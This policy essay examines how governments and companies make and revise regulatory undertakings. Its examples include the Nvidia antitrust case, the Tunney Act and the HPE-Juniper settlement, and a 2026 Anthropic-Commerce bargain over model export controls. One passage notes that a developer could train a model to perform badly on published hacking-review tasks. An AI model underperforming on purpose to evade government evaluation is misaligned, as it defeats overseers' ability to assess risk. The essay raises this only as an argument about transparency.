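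China's market regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls again. In September 2025, during trade talks with the US, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the 2020 conditions. The one-sentence statement named no penalty, according to PBS's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*. Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) reports that the maximum fine is 10% of a year's revenue.

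The regulator didn't say which condition Nvidia had broken. According to Digital Watch's *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*, the 2020 terms also banned forced bundling and unreasonable trading conditions, neither of which American law required. So the finding may be about ordinary misconduct. But the timing suggests it was at least partly a bargaining move, and a supply promise that Nvidia could no longer keep gave China convenient leverage.

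AI companies could easily end up in the same position. Had Anthropic promised a European regulator 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model, Lutnick's order of June 2026 would have forced it to break that promise the same evening. An undertaking can excuse the company while a foreign order makes compliance illegal, as long as the company promptly tells the authority and keeps complying as far as it lawfully can. The excuse shouldn't apply if the company asked for the foreign order.

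### When the government wants more

Officials can also make new demands once a company has spent money on complying. If a shutdown would cost the company $900 million, it will probably accept a new demand costing $100 million, even if it has kept every promise. A company that expects this has a reason to offer less at the start and save some concessions for later.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change, so Anthropic has little published protection against new demands. A new commerce secretary could quietly drop the undertakings or threaten new controls to get much more. By contrast, the Justice Department had to ask a judge when it wanted to tighten and extend Live Nation's consent decree in 2020.

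Carr's attack on EchoStar's extension shows that this can happen to a company that has met its milestones. It also shows why the way officials grant a concession matters to the company, because the next chairman can easily call an extension a favour if staff approved it in days without a public hearing.

Governments need some room to change terms. If testers discovered next month that current models could help people attack power grids in a way nobody had considered in June, it would make no sense to hold Commerce to the old list. The difficulty is letting governments respond to new dangers without also letting them add demands simply because they want more. In June, Anthropic asked for "a durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, and for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

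### Undertakings when a new model arrives

Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 twice since June. According to Spencer Fane, its commitment on protocols and standards applies to current and future releases. But the measures that ended the dispute were narrower, because the government and Anthropic designed them for Fable 5.

Anthropic released the first replacement, Fable 5.1, nine weeks after the controls ended. One point in dispute had been whether the public could use the model to find flaws in software, and any user can now look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic designed the other safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before, and gave them a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

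This may well have been the right decision. Anthropic had argued all along that finding such flaws was routine defensive work, and it already allowed it on another model, Opus 5. None of the published undertakings required Anthropic to keep blocking it. But the card's account of the new cyber safeguards doesn't mention whether Commerce agreed to the change. Either the two sides amended their bargain in private, or Anthropic relaxed a restriction close to the one that had got its product back on the market without Commerce's agreement, and Commerce took no visible action.

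Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains who can use them by citing Anthropic's own safeguards and vetting, not the June undertakings. Fable's protections against misuse in hacking and biology allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, and organisations that want Mythos can apply through Anthropic's verification programmes. By contrast, in late June Lutnick had attached a list of approved Mythos users to his letter, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on adding more. Officials may still have a say in who gets Mythos.

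Commentators focused on other matters, so outsiders can only guess whether Commerce thinks the June promises cover the 5.2 models. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), connected the release with an outside report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) disputed the company's risk assessments.

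Anthropic's promise of early government access depends on whether a new model "materially" advances the frontier. Mowshowitz describes a similar problem with the company's internal biology risk thresholds. Each model is a little better than the last, the company decides that the increase isn't enough to cross the threshold, and nobody outside the company knows how large an increase would be enough.

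An undertaking might require government testing of any model that scores at least 20% higher on a hacking test than the one before it. If each new model scores 8% higher than the last, none qualifies. After six releases, the score has risen by about 59% (1.08⁶ − 1), and officials haven't tested any of the six models. If the undertaking instead compares each model with the last one that officials tested, the third release qualifies because its score is about 26% higher (1.08³ − 1).

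### Rules for changing a promise

An authority and a company can agree at the start on how to change their bargain, while both still have something to lose. The following terms would suit Anthropic's undertakings, although neither side has proposed them:

> Either side may ask to change a term by publishing the request, its reasons and its evidence. Others may comment for 30 days, and the government then publishes its decision with reasons. The side making the request must prove that circumstances have changed since the last review, that it did not cause them to change, and that the new term is no broader than necessary. A new administration does not count as a change of circumstances. In an emergency, the government may impose a new term at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the government publishes its reasons.

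Each side could black out technical details that would help an attacker. Ballad's public correspondence suggests that publishing requests is practical even when there are dozens. The authority should also publish a running total of what it has waived, so that it considers earlier waivers when it judges each new request.

The burden of proof would have made some difference in the Dish case. In 2024, EchoStar would have had to show publicly why it needed three more years and how it would pay for the network. It might still have got the extension, perhaps with conditions on its finances. In 2025, Carr would have had to show that circumstances had changed, and the change of chairman would not have been enough. A later government could ignore such a rule unless a court or a statute backed it, but it would have to do so openly.

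The two sides should review the terms every six months and before any release that lets users do something the previous model blocked. Under the second rule, Anthropic would have had to raise the Fable 5.1 change with Commerce in advance, and the public would know the answer.

The terms also need a test for when a promise ends. Southern Maine's expired after six years, on a date fixed in advance, whether or not patients had anywhere else to go. A better test would have been whether a competing hospital had opened nearby. A duty to block certain hacking tasks could end once people can get equally good help from a model that anyone can download, because blocking those tasks on one company's model would then mostly inconvenience its honest customers.

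A promise to report misuse still has a purpose when many models can help with attacks, because the government still wants to know about those attacks. That duty could run for two years and then end unless the government shows that the reports are useful. A hospital monopoly doesn't fade in two years, so in that case the company should have to prove that its promises are no longer needed.

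## Ruling out undisclosed side deals

Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept its promises only if they know what it promised. Suppose the unpublished terms of Anthropic's June bargain give it 72 hours to report misuse, and a newspaper learns that one report took 60 hours. Readers who assume a one-day limit would wrongly accuse the company of a breach. If the limit were instead 24 hours, Anthropic could say it had reported promptly, and nobody outside could contradict it.

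Hidden terms also make it hard to tell a safety bargain from a political favour. If the published text mentions only an improved safeguard, readers can't tell whether the government lifted a ban for that reason or because the company agreed to pay for something the president wanted. The US government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China was a questionable condition, but Trump announced it, so senators could object within four days.

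American antitrust law has had rules against hidden terms for half a century.

### How the Tunney Act works

In 1971, the Justice Department let the conglomerate ITT keep the Hartford Fire Insurance Company if it sold several smaller businesses. The next year, senators questioned Richard Kleindienst, President Nixon's nominee for attorney general, about the settlement. Critics alleged that ITT had offered to help finance the 1972 Republican convention in exchange, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). Senator John Tunney responded with a bill meant to give "the courtroom rather than the backroom" the last word, in a phrase quoted by the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against monopolies. Congress passed the bill in 1974.

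The Tunney Act applies when the Justice Department wants to settle an antitrust suit with a consent decree. The department files the proposed decree in court and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 60 days before it can take effect. It also places summaries in newspapers.

The department must publish a competitive impact statement with the decree. The statement has to explain what the case was about, what the decree requires and how it should affect competition. It must also explain any unusual circumstances behind the deal and describe the alternatives the department "actually considered", so readers can see what the government gave up.

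The department must also release any documents it considered "determinative" when it drew up the settlement. Courts have read that word narrowly, and the department often reports that it has no such documents, so this step rarely reveals much.

The company must also describe, within ten days of the filing, every communication made on its behalf to any federal official that was relevant to the settlement. The only exception is for talks between the Justice Department and the company's lawyers of record (those formally representing it in the case) with nobody else from the company's side present. Congress wanted companies to disclose lobbying, such as a lobbyist's call to the White House, while keeping ordinary legal negotiation private.

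The public then has 60 days to comment, and the department publishes the comments with its reply. Finally, a judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest. The judge considers the decree's effect on competition, its enforcement terms, its duration, any ambiguity and the likely effects of the alternatives. The judge may hear witnesses or let other parties join the case but doesn't have to.

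Judges have limited power under the Act. In 1995, an appeals court suggested that they should approve almost any settlement that didn't make a "mockery of the judicial function", and Congress amended the Act in 2004 to make clear that they could do more. But a judge still can't write a better settlement. If the judge refuses to approve a decree, the department can drop its suit, and the merger then goes ahead with no conditions. The Act also doesn't cover FTC settlements, or deals in which the government never sues.

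### The settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise

The Act's biggest recent test began in January 2025, when the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for big organisations. Together with the market leader, Cisco, they had more than 70% of the market.

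The two sides settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a wireless business aimed mainly at smaller customers, and license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. Instant On had about 0.1% of the market in dispute, according to Carl Shapiro, an economist who later gave evidence for a group of states. HPE completed the purchase on 2 July, eight days before the department published the settlement in the Federal Register.

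HPE had hired three advisers with political connections. William Levi had helped identify candidates for senior jobs in Trump's Justice Department. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who became the department's antitrust chief. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the vice president and the CIA director.

In April, HPE began offering an "Invest in America Plan" that had nothing to do with wireless networks. It promised more than $70 billion of spending in the US over five years, a bigger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for university engineering programmes. In May, HPE proposed making its promises about American jobs, work visas and education grants "material terms" of the settlement that a court could enforce.

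Slater objected "vehemently" to including such a plan, according to her deputy Roger Alford. Her division also rejected HPE's other offers and asked it to sell Juniper's whole wireless business. William Rinner, another of her deputies, said in a speech on 4 June that the division would not negotiate "off-the-books" relief. HPE then bypassed the division and went to Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general. It reached a deal with Woodward.

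At 4:54 a.m. on the last day, HPE sent the department a draft that still contained the investment plan, along with a promise not to raise prices for a year, except for inflation, and a $70 million fine for breaking that promise. Neither the investment plan nor the price promise was in the settlement HPE filed that night. HPE had also sent the department a draft of the competitive impact statement, in which the government is supposed to explain the deal to the public. Rinner testified that officials made no significant changes to it apart from removing the price promise.

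When a term disappears on the last day, officials may have rejected it, or the two sides may still have agreed to it but left it out of the text. The Wall Street Journal reported that HPE had agreed to create jobs at an American facility, and that the promise was left out of the antitrust decree because officials weren't sure the decree could legally include it. An HPE spokesman denied that the settlement included any such commitment. Both accounts appear in *Comments of Former Professional Employees of the Antitrust Division*, one of the public comments on the decree.

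### What the states uncovered

In October 2025, the attorneys general of twelve states and Washington, D.C. asked to join the case. Judge P. Casey Pitts agreed and let them demand documents and question witnesses for almost three months. On 12 August 2026, he approved the settlement. His order establishes only some of what critics had claimed.

| Claim | Who made it | What Judge Pitts decided |
|---|---|---|
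| HPE left contacts with officials out of its disclosure | States and other critics | True, and a violation of the Act |
| The Justice Department hid alternatives it had considered | States | True, and a violation of the Act |
| Senior officials overrode the antitrust staff | Press reports and the states | True |
| Davis threatened to destroy Slater's job if she didn't approve the deal | Alford, who says Slater told him | Recorded the testimony but made no finding |
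| HPE made an unpublished promise about American jobs | Wall Street Journal | Recorded HPE's denial but made no finding |
| Mizelle and Woodward "perverted justice" | Alford, whom the department had fired for "insubordination" | Made no finding; left any wrongdoing to separate legal or political action |

HPE's disclosure did not mention Schwartz, who had spoken to Mizelle and Woodward. He and an HPE executive had also met the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official. HPE argued that the national security meetings were not "about the settlement", but the Act covers anything relevant to it. The department had told the public that the only alternative was a full trial, but it had also considered a bigger divestiture, the investment plan and the price promise.

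Judge Pitts concluded that these violations didn't justify rejecting the deal, because the states had since revealed the missing facts. That reasoning gives companies an incentive to hide contacts, because the settlement survives whether or not anyone discovers them.

The judge approved the decree mainly because the government might otherwise have lost at trial or dropped the case. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026) goes further, describing the settlement as approved after the administration "threatened to dismiss the lawsuit". The order mentions no threat, only "at least a reasonable chance" that the government would drop the case.

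The judge also considered the investment plan as an alternative remedy and found its effects irrelevant because it had no connection to wireless networks. So even if the states had proved that the promise secretly survived, he might not have had grounds to reject the decree over it. Under the Act, the court assesses whether a settlement is good enough for competition, and a political favour does not necessarily affect competition.

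Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) said the decision raised doubts about whether the Act still has any force. The law professor Shubha Ghosh's *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons* instead drew lessons about its "continued viability". Both views have some merit. The Act was a weak way to stop the deal, though the states can still bring their own suit against the merger. It was a good way to find out about the deal, since without it the states would have had no proceeding to join. But the discoveries depended on thirteen attorneys general being willing to spend months on the case, and few settlements attract that much attention.

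### Skydance, Paramount and the free advertising

Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, bought Paramount in an $8 billion deal in 2025. The Tunney Act didn't apply because the government never sued to block the deal. The deal still needed approval from the FCC because Paramount's CBS network owns licensed television stations. The FCC approved it two to one on 24 July.

Skydance had made written promises, which the FCC published. The new company would employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. It would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and would offer programming with a range of political viewpoints. Critics thought the government should not ask a news organisation for such promises, but they could read them. Anyone can also check whether the company appointed an ombudsman.

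A separate dispute makes the approval look more suspicious. Trump had sued CBS over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Three weeks before the FCC's decision, Paramount agreed to settle for $16 million, most of it for his future presidential library. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the agency's review.

Two days before the approval, Trump wrote on his social network that he expected another $20 million from the new owners in advertising, public service announcements or similar programming. Paramount had already said its settlement included no such announcements and that it knew of no other promises to him. The published merger terms don't mention them either.

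Trump's post is evidence that he expected advertising, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Skydance promised it. Paramount's denial doesn't settle the matter, because Trump said the advertising would come from the new owners, and Paramount might not have known what they had told him. Skydance and Trump would both have to deny the promise to rule it out, but Trump had claimed it existed.

Free advertising would be easier to spot than most favours because it airs on television. A researcher could count the public service announcements on CBS and compare the total with earlier years. But broadcasters run these announcements all the time, so an increase wouldn't prove that CBS was keeping a secret promise.

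The FCC requires people to disclose most lobbying of its own officials in a case like this, but not a private conversation between a company's owner and the president. A disclosure rule for AI would have the same gap if it covered only the Commerce Department.

### What remains unpublished in the AI bargains

No equivalent of the Tunney Act covers deals between AI companies and the government. If one had applied to the June bargain, Commerce would have had to publish Lutnick's letters in full and describe the alternatives it had considered, such as its early demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic would have had to list its contacts with officials outside the Commerce Department. Instead, the public knows the letters mainly from excerpts quoted by reporters and lawyers.

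The government's wider rules are also secret. Executive Order 14409 called for a framework for early government access to new models. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished it in early August but declined to publish it. On 5 August, De Mooy wrote that the White House now said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

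The administration can reasonably keep some of this secret. If it published the exact hacking tasks that trigger a review, foreign governments would learn what American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to do badly on those tasks. These risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review may last or who decides. De Mooy points out that officials have long published technical limits in export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

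The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration, worries that secrecy could hide officials demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of its release, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened, but the public record might look much the same if one had.

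### Two letters from Congress

On 18 June, while the talks were still going on, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process, and criteria for restoring access to the models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June, and Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 that day.

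Whether or not Lutnick replied, five Democratic senators asked about much the same things in August. In a letter to him and five other senior officials, released by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), they complained that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view" and asked nine questions.

The senators' seventh question, the most useful for finding side deals, concerns model changes that officials request "formally or informally", including under threat of export controls. The senators asked what law allows such requests and how officials record them to comply with the Freedom of Information Act, the Federal Records Act and other laws.

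Anthropic announced that it had worked with the government on Fable 5's new classifier, so customers know why the model blocks certain requests. If an official had instead asked by phone for softer answers about a government policy, and Anthropic had agreed, customers would have seen only slightly different answers and might have assumed that Anthropic had chosen them.

Public-records law can help uncover an undisclosed request only if someone writes the request down. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document important decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for copies, though agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, and the public generally can't seek their records until five years after the president leaves office. A request from the White House chief of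 staff would therefore be much harder to uncover than one from the Commerce Department.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That deadline fell in early September. Officials may have replied, but they published no framework, and Conner still considered basic questions open about six weeks after the deadline.

Congress may soon be able to insist on answers. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine AI policy from January. The firm advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. It also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the new White House ballroom.

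### A disclosure checklist

An authority that wanted to show it had no side deal could combine six kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, with narrow security redactions | Written conditions that are vague or unrelated to safety | Anything the two sides left out of the text |
| Log of contacts | Lobbyists, donors or competitors who tried to influence the decision | Calls that nobody logged |
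| Signed statements that no other terms exist | Promises that the signers know about | Lies, and promises by people who didn't sign |
| Classified annex for Congress | Improper terms hidden behind a security redaction | Terms left out of the annex too |
| Inspector general's check | Emails and drafts that contradict the published account | Unrecorded conversations, and dealings in other departments |
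| Securities filings | Promises big enough to matter to investors | Small favours, and companies that don't file |

Officials should mark where they have removed something from the text and give a general reason, such as "method of attack". Deadlines, penalties and payments should nearly always stay in, because they rarely help an attacker.

A log for AI would need to cover more people than the Tunney Act, which covers only contacts on behalf of the company that is settling. In June, Amazon's chief executive and at least five other companies contacted officials about Fable 5, and some of them may have had commercial interests in the outcome. The log should cover the White House and anyone who lobbies for or against a restriction. It should also summarise what people discussed, since HPE's disclosure gave little more than names and dates.

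The signed statement should cover promises that the two sides dropped as well as those they kept. Neither Anthropic nor Commerce has proposed wording like this, but the company's chief executive and the commerce secretary could both sign it:

> The attached list contains every promise, payment, investment, donation or other benefit that either side offered, requested or expects in connection with this decision. It includes written and spoken offers, no matter who would benefit. We have marked the ones we dropped. We will publish any addition within five days.

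"Whoever would benefit" would cover free advertising for a president as well as a payment to the Treasury. "Expects" would cover an understanding reached without a formal offer. The statement would make a later denial harder, and a company executive who knowingly lied in it could face prosecution. Some people will lie anyway. Kleindienst told senators that the White House hadn't interfered in the ITT case, though Nixon had ordered him to drop an appeal. He later pleaded guilty to failing to testify fully.

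A classified annex lets a few members of Congress check whether the redactions protect security. They couldn't publish what they found, but they could object in private or hold up the department's funding. Members of both parties should see it, because the president's own party may not want to find a problem.

An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, can go further by reading officials' emails and interviewing them. The states' discovery in the HPE case worked similarly and turned up the 4:54 a.m. draft. De Mooy suggests that officials who fail to publish required reports about AI reviews should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. But inspectors general have limited independence because a president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office.

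One advantage of securities filings is that investors can sue over misleading ones. Anthropic will face that risk once it sells shares to the public. But companies generally only have to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. The $20 million of advertising that Trump described would be about 0.07% of Paramount's annual revenue, so it might never appear in a filing.

### Why a clean result isn't proof

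Even if all six checks found nothing, a side deal could still exist. Let *p* be the chance of a side deal before anyone looks, and *d* the chance that the checks would find one if it existed. If they find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the remaining chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *d* is 60%. A clean result lowers the chance of a side deal to about 4%. A second, independent check that was equally good and also clean would lower it to under 2%. In practice the checks aren't independent, because an unwritten agreement made over dinner may escape all of them.

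Companies and officials can exchange favours without discussing them. A company that wants approval might donate, unasked, to a project the president cares about, and an official might notice. Both could then truthfully sign a statement that they had made no other promises. Published approval criteria would help more here than further disclosure, because a company that can show it meets them has less reason to offer a gift, and officials would have to explain any decision to reject it.
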